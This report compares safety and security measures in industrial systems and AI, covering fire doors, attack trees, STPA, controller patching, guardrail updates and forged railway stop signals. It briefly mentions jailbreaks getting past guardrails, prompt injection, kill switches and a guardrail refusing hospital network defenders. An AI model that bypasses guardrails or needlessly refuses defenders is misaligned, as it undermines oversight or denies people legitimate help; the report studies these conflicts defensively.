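# Conflicts between safety measures and security measures, from industrial systems to AI

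## Safety, security and how their measures interact

Safety engineering protects people from accidents, and security engineering protects systems from attackers. The two disciplines developed separately, with different standards and training. Both apply wherever software controls physical equipment, and a measure that improves one can weaken the other. The standard example is a door that has to keep intruders out but let people escape a fire.

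In a building that only staff may enter, a fire engineer wants the exit door unlocked during a fire because people trapped behind it may die, while a security engineer wants it locked at all times to keep burglars out. Kriaa's doctoral thesis on industrial control, *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (2016), cites four earlier papers that use this example. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys fourteen modelling methods and models the door in each one that can represent it.

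*Safety* means protecting people and the world from harm by a system, chiefly through accident or malfunction. *Security* means protecting a system and its data from deliberate attack or misuse. A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can do no further harm. For a factory press, this is usually a full stop; for the door in a fire, it is "unlocked". If the power goes out, a *fail-safe* electric lock releases to protect the people inside, while a *fail-secure* one stays shut to keep intruders out. The buyer decides in advance which loss to risk when the power fails and nobody is there to choose.

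A push bar removes much of the conflict between fire escape and locked doors. It opens the door from inside while the door stays locked from outside, and people fleeing a fire and burglars mostly come from opposite sides. But firefighters still need to get in, and a thief who is already inside can walk out. Where the fire alarm releases the lock, an intruder can open the door by setting off the alarm, which Kolb and colleagues give as an example of how attackers exploit safety features. Engineers disagree about how far better design can reduce other conflicts in the same way.

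People also use the terms "safety" and "security" inconsistently. German and Spanish each have a single word for both ideas, *Sicherheit* and *seguridad*, and even in English, electrical and nuclear engineers use the terms differently. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, warned that such ambiguities waste time early in a design and leave some risks uncovered. According to Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, the SEMA framework distinguishes safety from security by where a danger comes from (accident or malice) and what it harms (the system or its surroundings). Kriaa distinguishes them by origin alone. The choice between these rules matters for AI, though not for the door example.

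### Failure rates and adversaries

Safety engineers can estimate risk reasonably well by counting past accidents, because fires, worn valves and stuck relays occur at fairly stable rates. Kriaa contrasts this with the work of security analysts, who usually do not know who the attackers are, face a very wide range of possible scenarios, and have to guess at skill and motive. Safety engineers therefore use probabilities routinely, while their use in security work is contested. Ian Verhappen, an engineer, writes in Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024) that safety analysis weighs severity against likelihood, while security analysis sets the likelihood of an incident at one.

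The diagrams that the two professions draw make the difference exact. A *fault tree* starts from a disaster and works down to its causes. In the door example of Kolb and colleagues, it takes both a fire *and* a locked door to trap somebody. An *attack tree* does the same for an attacker's goal and the steps towards it. The two look alike until a goal has alternative causes, A *or* B. The fault tree then computes the total probability,

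P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

whereas the attack tree takes whichever of P(A) and P(B) is larger. With two independent causes at 10% each (invented figures), the fault tree gives 19% and the attack tree 10%. Accidents do not choose, so every cause adds to the total. An attacker does choose, and the attack tree scores only the best route. (An attacker who may try the second route after failing at the first would do better than 10%, so the rule suits a single attempt.)

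An adversary matters more to a risk estimate when harm requires several causes to coincide. Suppose a lock jams on one day in a thousand and a fire breaks out on one day in ten thousand. If the events are independent, both happen on the same day once in ten million days, and a safety engineer may reasonably turn to other risks. That estimate is useless against an arsonist who wedges the door shut and then lights the fire. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that nobody is arranging the events, but an adversary can make them coincide and choose the moment when they will do the most harm.

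Security analysis also uses numbers. Attack trees often include estimates of cost, effort and required skill, and Kriaa's own method, demonstrated on a pumped-storage hydroelectric plant, computes probabilities for failures and attacks in one model. Verhappen's "one" is a planning rule, since no plant suffers a successful attack every day. The dispute is over how well last year's frequencies predict next year's when attackers can read the same reports as defenders.

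Priorities also differ. Office security traditionally ranks confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability (the system is there when needed). Kriaa reports the reverse order for industrial control, because an unexpected outage can injure people and a leaked sensor reading should not. Plants therefore put off software updates that require a restart. This looks like negligence to a specialist from an office network, but a plant engineer sees an unplanned restart as a hazard. In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis list cultural approach, along with technique and risk method, among the things that make the two fields hard to integrate.

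### Four relations between measures

Conflict is one of several ways that safety and security measures in the same system can interact. *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2009) described interactions ranging from reinforcement to strong antagonism. Later authors use a list of four types of interaction from Piètre-Cambacédès's subsequent work, which Li and Hankin credit to a 2010 paper by Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou. Kolb and colleagues took the list from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) and tried to make it more precise.

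*Independence* means that a measure in one field has no effect on the other. Kriaa's example is redundancy. A plant that installs a second, identical controller can survive the failure of the first, but it is no more secure, because a flaw that lets an attacker into one controller lets the attacker into both. Identifying such cases is useful because engineers tend to assume that a safety review will also catch security problems.

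*Conditional dependency* means that one property holds only if the other does. Railway signalling keeps trains apart only while nobody has tampered with the sensor data, so its safety depends on its security. Security can also depend on safety. After an accident, safety alarms may take priority on the operators' screens and displace intrusion warnings.

*Mutual reinforcement* means that a measure taken for safety also improves security, or the reverse. Control networks commonly add a checksum to each message. This is a short number computed from the message's contents, which lets the receiver tell when interference has garbled it. A checksum does not protect against forgery, because a forger can compute a new one. A *message authentication code* is also computed from the contents, but with a secret key, so it detects both random errors and forgeries. Kriaa cites work by Novak in which the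 authentication code replaces the checksum.

*Antagonism* means that a measure that improves safety weakens security, or the reverse. Kriaa repeats a story about a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. Its designers had made the doors unlock after a roll-over so that passengers could get out. The car detected a roll-over by the weight on its roof, so thieves unlocked the doors by jumping on it.

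Li and Hankin describe the opposite case, in which a security measure undermines safety, using a hypothetical pipeline. Two sensors monitor the pressure, one remote unit controls a pump, and another controls a valve. Both units take orders from a control centre. The pump and valve must both shut off when a sensor reports an abnormal reading. If an attacker jams the connections, this primary protection fails and a backup "reflex action" takes over. A newly installed security patch then accidentally blocks the reflex action, leaving the pipeline without its last protection. Nobody has reported this from a real pipeline, so the example shows that such a conflict is possible, but not how often it occurs.

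A purchasing decision can also create antagonism between safety and security. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues point out that safety-critical systems benefit from widely sold standard components, whose design flaws and failure rates are known. But the designs are usually public, and someone who finds a vulnerability in one installation can exploit it wherever the component is used.

These definitions are looser than they appear. Li and Hankin score a system's safety by counting the "safe" descriptions that its state matches and subtracting the "unsafe" ones, and they score security the same way. A change is antagonistic when one score rises and the other falls, and reinforcing when one rises and the other does not fall. The duplicate controller, which Kriaa classifies as independence, would therefore count as reinforcement. The scores also weight every description equally, however serious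 the harm. Kolb and colleagues first call two undesirable events antagonistic if some third event always brings about at least one of them. The door does not meet this definition if it is taken literally, because on most nights there is neither a fire nor a burglar and nothing happens either way.

A version that they give for probabilistic networks works better. Applied to the door, it requires two inequalities to hold together:

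- P(trapped in a fire | door locked) > P(trapped in a fire | door unlocked)
- P(burglary | door unlocked) > P(burglary | door locked)

This form is the most useful for judging a disputed case because it shows how much evidence a claim of antagonism needs. The evidence must establish that the measure reduces one kind of harm and increases the other. An anecdote about a mishap supports at most one of the inequalities. Kolb and colleagues concluded that the exact nature of the interaction is "still ill-understood".

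### AI components and the two meanings of "AI safety"

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Training produces a file of numbers, the *weights*, and anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. A *guardrail* is training or a filter that makes an AI system refuse or block requests judged harmful. Many filters are *classifiers*, models that only sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". A *false positive* occurs when a classifier flags a harmless request as harmful, like a false fire alarm.

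An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Unlike a plain chatbot, it can send an email or delete a file. A *monitor* is software, often itself a model, that watches a model or agent and raises an alarm or halts it. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, and the *customer* is the person or organisation that uses the model, sometimes to build a product for others.

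"AI safety" is a broader term than "safety" in engineering. AI researchers and companies use it to cover accidents, misuse (such as getting a model to help write malicious software) and misaligned behaviour (a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend). The AI industry therefore calls a guardrail against misuse a safety measure, although a human adversary is trying to get past it. Under Kriaa's rule, which is based on the origin of the danger, it would be a security measure.

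The rest of this report classifies each measure as safety or security by what it directly protects. A firewall around a chemical plant counts as security because it directly protects the control system, although it also benefits the plant's neighbours. Misuse guardrails are safety measures, even though attackers probe them daily, because they protect people from what the model would otherwise produce. "AI safety" in quotation marks refers to the wider field.

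This choice affects any comparison with the fire door. People who want a forbidden answer study guardrails and reword their requests until one gets through, whereas a fire does not adapt to a door. A failure rate measured on last month's requests may therefore be a poor guide to next month's, so an AI safety measure can require a security engineer's reasoning. The fire engineer and the security engineer were also arguing about one building, while a guardrail on one system can weaken the security of another. If a guardrail stops a model from helping a hospital's technicians analyse an attack on their network, the model is as secure as before but the hospital is less secure. The older examples offer little guidance on such conflicts.

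### Candidate counterparts

The industrial literature suggests where to look for parallels. *Are safety and security in industrial systems antagonistic or complementary issues?* lists false alarms, active security measures and accumulated barriers among the situations where safety and security clashed. Kolb and colleagues mention passwords that protect patients' data but slow down staff in an emergency, and networked sensors that monitor a power plant but give hackers more ways in. Engineers call these entry points together the *attack surface*. *Two sides of the same coin* traces much of the tension to three opposed pairs: trust and distrust, transparency and confidentiality, and enabling and restricting movement. IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, had already given transparency and confidentiality their own heading in *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear security*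 (2009).

Four more terms appear in the table. *Denial of service* is an attack that makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users. A *kill switch* is a mechanism for disabling a chip, model or agent, often remotely. *Zero data retention* is a provider's promise not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request. *Least privilege* is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions required for its task. Every entry in the right-hand column is a hypothesis, and it fails if either of the two inequalities does not hold for the AI case.

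| Industrial conflict | What one side gains and the other loses | Candidate AI counterpart (hypothesis to be tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop that anyone can trigger | A fast route to the safe state; an easy way to halt the plant | A guardrail or monitor that an attacker sets off on purpose, causing denial of service |
| Protective barrier that holds up legitimate staff | Fewer intruders; slower help in an emergency | A guardrail that blocks misuse and also refuses people who defend computer systems |
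| Remote shut-off for equipment | Control over a dangerous machine from a distance; the same control for whoever steals the access | A kill switch in AI chips, models or agents |
| Diagnostic port | Mechanics find faults; attackers find an entrance | Deep access to a model for testers and auditors, which enlarges the attack surface |
| Safety log | Investigators can explain an accident; the log exposes secrets | Stored prompts and outputs that reveal misuse, against zero data retention |
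| Access control that blocks a protective action | An intruder can do less; so can the operator or the backup system | Least privilege and approval steps that contain a hijacked agent and may also stop an agent from preventing harm |

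## Three views on whether the conflicts are real

Engineers who agree that an emergency stop or a diagnostic port can help an attacker still disagree about how fundamental such conflicts are. On the *unification view*, safety and security are one engineering problem, and most conflicts come from poor or late design. On the *trade-off view*, some conflicts survive good design, and somebody has to settle them by setting explicit priorities. On the *separation view*, each discipline should keep its own analysis and assurance (the documented argument that a system is acceptable), with managed exchange between the two. Most authors lean towards one view but accept some points from another.

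### Unification: an insecure system cannot be called safe

Robin Bloomfield and his team at Adelard, a British consultancy, introduced the phrase "if it is not secure, it is not safe" in 2013. StJohn-Green argues in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* that an adversary breaks all the assumptions safety engineers make when they calculate how often a plant's protection will fail. They assume that the plant stays much as designed, that components fail independently and at random, and that the people working with it are honest. An adversary might, for instance, make the pumps oscillate while the sensors misreport.

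StJohn-Green gives the example of a disgruntled employee who wants a storage tank to overflow. The employee has to defeat both the control system and the safety system that backs it up, which StJohn-Green calls "a relatively simple task" for someone who knows the equipment and can reach it. Like the arsonist who wedges the fire door shut, this employee can deliberately cause two failures that would rarely happen together by chance.

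StJohn-Green thinks a safety team cannot simply add attacks to its existing analysis. Engineers build digital equipment in layers, and each layer's designers treat the one below as a finished block. The control engineer trusts the controller, and the controller's programmer trusts the chip and the software libraries. Every block has hidden flaws, and one person can rarely understand the whole system from top to bottom. An attack tree therefore includes only the attacks that the people who drew it could imagine, and they cannot show that it is complete.

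William Young and Nancy Leveson propose a method that does not depend on listing every attack. It extends Leveson's earlier work, which treats accidents as failures of control. In such a failure, the people and software in charge of a process do not keep it within limits, sometimes even though every component works as specified. Her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) both outline. Applied to the tank, the steps are as follows.

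1. Name the losses that nobody will accept and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Here the losses are injuries and a spill, and the hazardous state is a liquid level above the safe maximum.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down (controller to valve) and feedback coming up (sensor to controller).
3. For each command, look for four ways in which it can be unsafe: it is missing when needed, it comes when it does harm, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long.
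4. Work out how each unsafe command could arise. A stuck sensor, for instance, could make the controller treat a full tank as half empty.

Young and Leveson's security version, STPA-Sec, has similar steps. *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* (2017) describes the change as a shift from unintentional to intentional disruptions, so the analysis now covers forged sensor readings. The analyst tries to control vulnerabilities rather than anticipate each threat. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), this is more efficient because controlling one vulnerability may deal with several threats. A mechanical float that shuts the tank's inlet works equally well whether the sensor corroded or the employee tampered with it. Such examples make the unification view attractive because one device serves both safety and security.

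The method is weaker on flaws found after the design is finished. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, cite an automotive case study in which STPA-Sec helped most at the concept stage and could not meet all the assurance needs by itself. StJohn-Green also wants a bottom-up process alongside it, to catch vulnerabilities as people discover them. He accepts trade-offs, arguing that engineers already trade one safety goal against another and should treat trades between safety and security the same way. Where the two cannot be traded, he expects a wider redesign that may cost more or reduce what the system can do. This concedes a lot, because if the owner will not pay for the redesign, the conflict stays in the plant even though a better design is possible.

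### Trade-off: priorities that somebody has to set

Menon and Vidalis went looking for conflicts at each stage of a system's life. The table gives a selection from their taxonomy.

| Stage | Usual safety practice | Usual security practice |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Use several different systems so that no single failure is fatal | Expect a targeted attack to undermine that protection |
| Development | Change the development tools as little as possible | Keep the tools patched, because an attacker can exploit a frozen set |
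| Design | Prove the longest time a computation can take | Add random delays so that attackers cannot infer a secret key from timing |
| Maintenance | Revalidate the system after every change | Install patches as threats emerge |
| Incident response | Bring the wider system to a safe state, keeping some functions running | Quarantine the compromised part or switch it off |
| Risk assessment | Treat likelihood and consequence as independent | Expect a bigger prize to attract more attacks |

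Menon and Vidalis say that an entry does not prove a conflict in any particular system. The timing entry shows why. A designer can cap the random delay and include the cap in the worst-case calculation. If the process has time to spare, this removes nearly all of the conflict. If it has none, the designer must choose between a slower safety response and a more exposed key.

Their remedy is *defence in depth*, which means overlapping layers of protection. The engineer first settles the conflict in favour of safety or security, then identifies the hazard or vulnerability this leaves open and adds a layer on the other side to contain it. Agbo and Mehrpouyan, in *Conflict Analysis and Resolution of Safety and Security Boundary Conditions*, object that the extra layers can themselves cause conflicts. They have a point, since a firewall added to protect an unpatched controller also needs patches.

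Agbo and Mehrpouyan propose a six-phase method. Engineers analyse safety, analyse security, combine the results, search for conflicting requirements, resolve them, and rewrite the requirements. To find conflicts, they describe each command by who issues it, whether it is given or withheld, what it does, and in what context. A conflict exists where giving the command causes one harm and withholding it causes another. Their example is a variant of the fire door, an automatic door that shuts on anyone carrying metal.

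For the fifth phase they use a *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The engineer turns each limit into a true-or-false statement, such as "feed A is at most 30%". The paper illustrates the solver with the formula (a or b) and (not-a or b). If the solver tries a = true and b = false, the second bracket fails. It then goes back, changes its choice and records a new condition so as not to repeat the mistake. The useful condition here is "b", since b must be true whatever a is. (The paper records "a or not-a" instead, which is always true and so rules nothing out.)

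Agbo and Mehrpouyan's demonstration is less convincing than their outline. They simulated 50 hours at the Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard computer model of a chemical plant, first normally and then with three disturbances, one of them a slow drift in how the chemicals react. Feed A, which should stay between 24% and 30%, reached 100% under two of the disturbances and 45% under the third. They conclude that these disturbances should not be activated during production. The simulation shows the plant leaving its safe limits, but it doesn't show a security measure making the plant less safe. Under their formula, production also counts as normal when only one of three feeds is within its limits, which few plant engineers would accept. They leave to future work the more relevant case of an attack during which security requirements call for a shutdown, while safety requirements keep the plant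 running as long as its readings stay within limits.

Standards can also set a priority in advance. IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for industrial automation. One part emphasises *essential functions*, which Chemical Processing's *Address Safety And Security In Tandem* (2019) describes as functions that maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. Engineers usually summarise the rule as "security measures must not impair essential functions". A login screen, for example, should not keep an operator from halting a reactor. The rule settles cases in which the security measure is the only danger to the function, but not those in which leaving the measure out also endangers it, as with a missing patch on a safety controller.

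### Separation: two teams and a guarded network

Johnson and Kelly doubt that one method can serve both safety and security. No unified method had been widely adopted when they wrote, which they attribute to the methods' unrealistic assumptions about how projects run. Security teams are often too small to attend every meeting that a joint analysis requires. A single risk score for both fields discards too much information about uncertainty. Worse, several major security patches can arrive before the joint analysis can be repeated once.

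They think that if the teams ignore each other, conflicts surface late, when changes are expensive. They propose *independent co-assurance*, in which each team builds its own argument, with its own experts and at its own pace. Both arguments follow the same principles: define the requirements, preserve their intent as engineers break them down into detail, show that the system meets them, deal with any new dangers the software introduces, and match the level of confidence to the risk. The teams then enter their claims and evidence in a shared model and link related items, such as a software vulnerability and the hazard it could cause. They exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. When the record of a vulnerability changes, the linked hazard record changes too.

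Johnson and Kelly propose this but report no trial. Its weak spot is probably the links between hazards and vulnerabilities. People will be warned about a hazard only if someone has linked it to the vulnerability, and making those links takes people who understand both safety and security, whom Johnson and Kelly describe as scarce.

Separation can also be physical. Peter Sieber, who wrote the *Chemical Processing* article, works for HIMA, which sells safety controllers, so he has a commercial interest in keeping those controllers separate from other equipment. He describes draft guidance, IEC TS 63069, with three principles: protect safety functions from security-related influences, check every change for its effect on safety, and protect the security measures themselves, even during emergencies and tests. The safety and security teams receive the same initial risk analysis. The safety team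 gives its plan to the security team, and together they work out a protected environment for the safety system. They then check their measures against each other and resolve conflicts. If they can't resolve a conflict, they have to reduce the risk by some means outside the system.

The protected environment consists of *zones*, groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and *conduits*, the controlled connections between them. The safety controllers have their own zone. Operators still need to see what is happening there, so Chemical Processing suggests passing data through a server with a firewall on either side. If that is too slow, the safety system can instead be set to accept messages only from approved addresses. Engineers would bring in updates on checked portable memory, because hackers will try to get in through a permanent internet connection.

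### A certified controller that needs an urgent patch

Suppose a controller shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The plant has tested and certified a particular version of the controller's software. The manufacturer then announces a serious security flaw and issues a patch. Installing the patch changes the tested configuration, but leaving it out keeps a known flaw in the last line of defence.

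By StJohn-Green's argument, the old certificate gives little assurance, because it assumed that nobody would interfere with the controller and the plant now knows of a way to do so. An analyst can use STPA to make the problem more precise by treating "install the patch" as a command and checking the four ways it can be unsafe. Without the patch, an attacker can disable the shutdown. With it, the new code may react too slowly. The patch may be installed before testing or after the attack, and an installation that stops halfway may leave the controller inoperative. The analysis leads to two requirements. The reactor must not run while protected by untested code, and an attacker must not be able to reach a controller with a known flaw. The plant can meet both if it can stop the reactor or isolate the controller until the tests are done. The requirements conflict only when production has to continue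 and the controller has to stay connected. The conflict therefore also depends on the production schedule, and the unification view is most useful for showing this.

The trade-off view starts from the plants that can do neither. With some invented figures, suppose that testing takes 30 days and would catch any fault, that an untested patch has one chance in a thousand of disabling the shutdown, and that a successful attack would disable it as well. Let p be the chance of such an attack on any given day. Waiting is the better choice only if

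30 × p < 1/1,000,

that is, if p is below one in 30,000. The plant might estimate the risk of a bad patch from earlier patches. It has no comparable record for p, which Menon and Vidalis expect to vary with the attackers' circumstances, public knowledge of the flaw and the availability of a patch. A manager therefore has to set a priority on weak evidence. Defence in depth softens the consequences: a plant that waits can add a network filter, and one that patches at once can add an independent relief valve.

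Under the separation view, the plant should have dealt with the problem years earlier. Sieber notes that engineers usually cannot verify a safety system while it is operating, so monthly or weekly patches would rule out, say, a year of uninterrupted running. He therefore recommends *decoupling*, which means putting the safety devices in a protected zone and choosing devices that do not need regular patches. The security team can then update the firewall outside on its own schedule without disturbing the certified code. This makes the patch less urgent, but an insider or an infected memory stick can still get past the firewall, and the zone has to include the engineering workstations that can change the controller's program.

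Early design can resolve most of the conflict over patching safety controllers. If a plant has an isolated controller and a full test rig, patching is a scheduling problem, but a plant with neither faces a real conflict that redesign cannot remove quickly. Data on how often patches break safety functions, and on how often attackers exploit known flaws in isolated controllers, would show how much of the conflict remains at well-designed plants.

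### A guardrail updated after the evaluation

In the AI form of the case, a provider evaluates a model together with its guardrail, and somebody later finds a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past the guardrail. The provider then retrains the model or changes the filter, so the published results now describe a system that no customer uses. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, call the wider pattern an "adversarial cycle", in which attackers exploit a flaw and the fix may bring new safety risks or a new security hole, such as a subtler way round the defences against *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They do not measure how often this happens.

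As in the chemical plant, a change can leave the running system different from the one that was tested. Testing an AI system causes much less disruption, however, because no reactor has to stop. A provider can test the new guardrail on a copy while customers keep using the old one, and can restore the old one if something goes wrong. The provider can also keep the filter separate from the model, roughly like a zone in a plant. Changing the filter then invalidates tests of the filter and model together, but not tests of the model alone.

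A provider lacks a clear definition of passing for a guardrail. A pressure controller passes if it closes a valve within a stated time, but no finite list covers all the harmful requests a guardrail has to refuse. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that developers typically train guardrails to perform well on a fixed collection of forbidden requests. Attackers look for requests outside that collection, so repeating the old tests after an update shows only whether the update broke something that used to work.

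A guardrail against misuse and the evaluation are both safety measures in the sense used here. If an update to the guardrail only leaves the evaluation out of date, two safety goals compete, one for speed and one for confidence. Safety and security are in antagonism when the update stops harmful answers but also makes the system easier to hijack. To measure how often that happens, providers would have to test the system with the same harmful requests and newly devised attacks before and after every update, including those that seemed to go well, and publish both sets of results.

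### What researchers have counted

Nobody has yet counted the conflicts in a representative sample of systems. The closest thing is a count of publications in *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a systematic review from ETH Zurich. It selected 213 publications on how safety and security affect each other, classified the types of relation, and examined how the choice of model influences what researchers analyse. The review found that the number of publications had risen sharply and that the models had become more varied. Researchers study the effect of security on safety much more often than the reverse. They also concentrate on negative relations, which the review calls impairment and antagonism, and scarcely analyse synergies.

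The larger number of papers on conflicts than on synergies is poor evidence that conflict is common. A lock that traps people in a fire is an obvious subject for a paper, but few people would write one about a message code that serves both safety and security. Researchers who set out to find conflicts will also find more of them. The shortage of papers on synergies does not support unification either, because it does not mean that synergies are plentiful and overlooked. A better count would classify every pair of safety and security measures in a set of projects chosen without regard to whether anything had gone wrong.

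The other imbalance matters more for AI. In several of the suspected AI conflicts, a safety measure weakens security, as when a log kept for oversight exposes secrets. The industrial literature has studied this direction less, so it has less to offer on these conflicts than its size suggests.

### Who holds these views about AI

Qi and colleagues come closest to the trade-off view. They define safety by the harm a system does to the outside world and security by the harm that outsiders do to the system, and they want those who manage AI risk to cover both explicitly. They also regard security as a precondition for safety in many cases, since an attacker who can switch off a guardrail has removed a safety measure. So far StJohn-Green would agree. But they add that the two goals can clash technically, and they locate the clash in what developers optimise. Write L for the harm or error a model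 produces. The typical safety aim is to

minimise the average of L over expected inputs,

and the typical security aim is to

minimise the largest L that an attacker can cause.

Suppose one model fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 90% of expert attacks, while another fails on 3% and 40% (invented figures). Neither is better on both measures. If no available model combines the 1% with the 40%, somebody has to decide which failures matter more. Qi and colleagues cite research on *adversarial training*, which trains a model on deliberately misleading inputs. This improves worst-case performance but lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. The studies they cite for such trade-offs date from 2018 to 2022, so they do not establish that a current chatbot's guardrail must have the same trade-off. A believer in unification can also reply that not having found a model that combines the lower failure rates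 does not prove that none exists.

Lin and colleagues take a more mixed position. They separate safety from security by intent, much as Kriaa does for industrial systems. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training is a safety failure, and one that writes malicious code because an attacker got round its filters is a security failure. They still recommend managing the two together, through joint design from the outset, mixed teams and monitoring for both accidents and intrusions. They call the two fields "mutually reinforcing" but acknowledge tensions. For example, openness about how a model works helps people debug it but may also show attackers its weaknesses. They argue by analogy and example and report no experiment that could show how many of these tensions good joint design removes.

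Neither paper recommends independent assurance in Johnson and Kelly's sense. Something like that separation exists in practice, however, and Qi and colleagues criticise its side effects. The US National Science Foundation excluded research on defence against adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such work in a separate programme. Qi and colleagues also found that Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 model used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about attacks on the model. Word counts are a crude measure, but their example from medicine supports the same criticism. The US regulator had risk-management rules for medical devices but still had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. When the fields are separate and lack the synchronisation points, people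 in each can assume that the other has covered a risk when neither has.

An organisation can also merge its departments without holding the unification view. According to slides from the Swiss university FHNW (2025), safety, security and information security have some conflicting goals, and Swiss Federal Railways has merged its departments for all three at corporate level.

### Whether a check can remove a conflict, and who bears the rest

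The three views differ most clearly on authentication, identity checks and cryptography. Unifiers can cite the secret-key message code that replaced a plain checksum and caught both noise and forgery. Encryption is a harder case for them. StJohn-Green reports that a security team may want to encrypt a command path while the safety team sees encryption as one more function that could fail. Sieber adds that encryption can interfere with the fault models behind certified safety protocols, so a connection may no longer behave as required when something breaks.

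A check removes a conflict when it can distinguish the legitimate user from the attacker and still works during the emergency. Push bars on fire doors meet both conditions fairly well because they distinguish people by which side of the door they are on, so nobody has to remember a password. A badge reader works less well in a fire, and it doesn't stop StJohn-Green's employee, whose badge is genuine. In some AI cases there may be nothing reliable to check. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical mark in AI-generated text. Qi and colleagues point out that every marked text has, in theory, an unmarked equivalent with the same meaning, and a well-informed attacker could substitute it. The watermark still helps readers when nobody is trying to remove it, so a developer may reasonably keep it for safety, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on it against fraud.

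Someone bears the consequences of any conflict that remains after the check. Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), in *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security*, argue that trade-offs exist in theory and in practice, and that managing them involves power relations within and beyond an organisation. StJohn-Green observes that in many companies the safety and security departments have no common superior below the board, and detailed design decisions that have to go that high are settled far too late. At the chemical plant, a manager who postpones a patch protects the production figures but leaves part of the risk with neighbours who were not consulted.

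With AI, the law may shift the burden further. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable for harm if it released a model with no guardrails. If it followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails, a court might find that the user's act relieved the company of responsibility. The injured person would then have a claim mainly against an attacker who may be impossible to identify. A unifier would want the company to spend more on the design, and a separatist would want the remaining risk written into both teams' assurance arguments. On the trade-off view, someone with the authority to accept that risk must do so by name, and the people exposed to it have a reasonable claim to be heard first.

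## Emergency stops that an attacker can trigger

A track worker who sees a car stuck on a level crossing may have only seconds to halt the next train. Designers therefore let one simple action trigger an emergency stop, without a supervisor's approval, and make the stop override whatever else the equipment is doing. Many systems also stop by themselves when the power or a radio link fails, so that a broken wire cannot prevent a stop. These features also help an attacker who only wants to halt the equipment. Such an attacker can use the protection as designed, whereas disabling a stop, as in the attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controller, requires defeating it.

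The preference for stopping follows from unequal losses. Suppose that a needless stop costs 50,000 euros and that ignoring a real alarm costs 100 million (invented figures). If p is the chance that an alarm is genuine, a driver should brake whenever

p × 100,000,000 > 50,000,

that is, whenever more than one alarm in 2,000 is genuine. A prankster can therefore send hundreds of false alarms, and the driver is still right to brake for the next one.

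### Forged commands on three railways

In Poland, a signal called *radio-stop* applies the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. It consists of three consecutive tones at 150.100 megahertz, and nothing in it shows who sent it. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told *Wired* that 30 dollars' worth of radio equipment was enough to send the signal and that railway forums and YouTube had described the method for years (Paganini, 2023, *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways*).

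Somebody sent unauthorised stop signals to trains near Szczecin on the night of 25 August 2023. The infrastructure operator, PKP PLK, reported delays on more than 20 connections, according to Notes from Poland (2023). Two days later, police in Białystok detained two men, one of them a police officer, whom prosecutors accuse of sending three more stop signals. Unauthorised signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions the following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). The Russian anthem reportedly also played over railway radios during the weekend's disruption. A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country, citing the coming election and the war in Ukraine. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish cybersecurity site, called the stops pranks and objected to the word "hacking", since the system accepts the tones from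 anyone. The motive makes little difference to an engineer, because a saboteur and a prankster would need the same cheap radio.

PKP PLK responded by checking each alarm after the train had stopped. Its head, Ireneusz Merchel, explains in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and the driver speak immediately to find out whether the signal came from their area. If it did not, the train leaves within minutes. This procedure shortens the stops caused by false alarms without delaying the response to genuine ones. The lasting remedy is new radio equipment, but when Merchel spoke, the train companies still had to replace 42% of their devices.

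The American weakness is in the link between the two ends of a train. A device on the last car sends status data to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. The receiver checks each message using its BCH checksum, a code that works much like a divisibility rule. Suppose the command is 41 and every valid message must be a multiple of 97. The sender appends 71, because 4171 = 43 × 97. If noise changes this to 4191, which is not a multiple of 97, the receiver discards the message. But an attacker who wants to send command 42 can do the same calculation and append 68, because 4268 = 44 × 97. (A real BCH code divides polynomials instead of whole numbers, but its rule is just as public.) The checksum therefore protects the brakes from interference but doesn't stop someone with a transmitter from sending a valid command.

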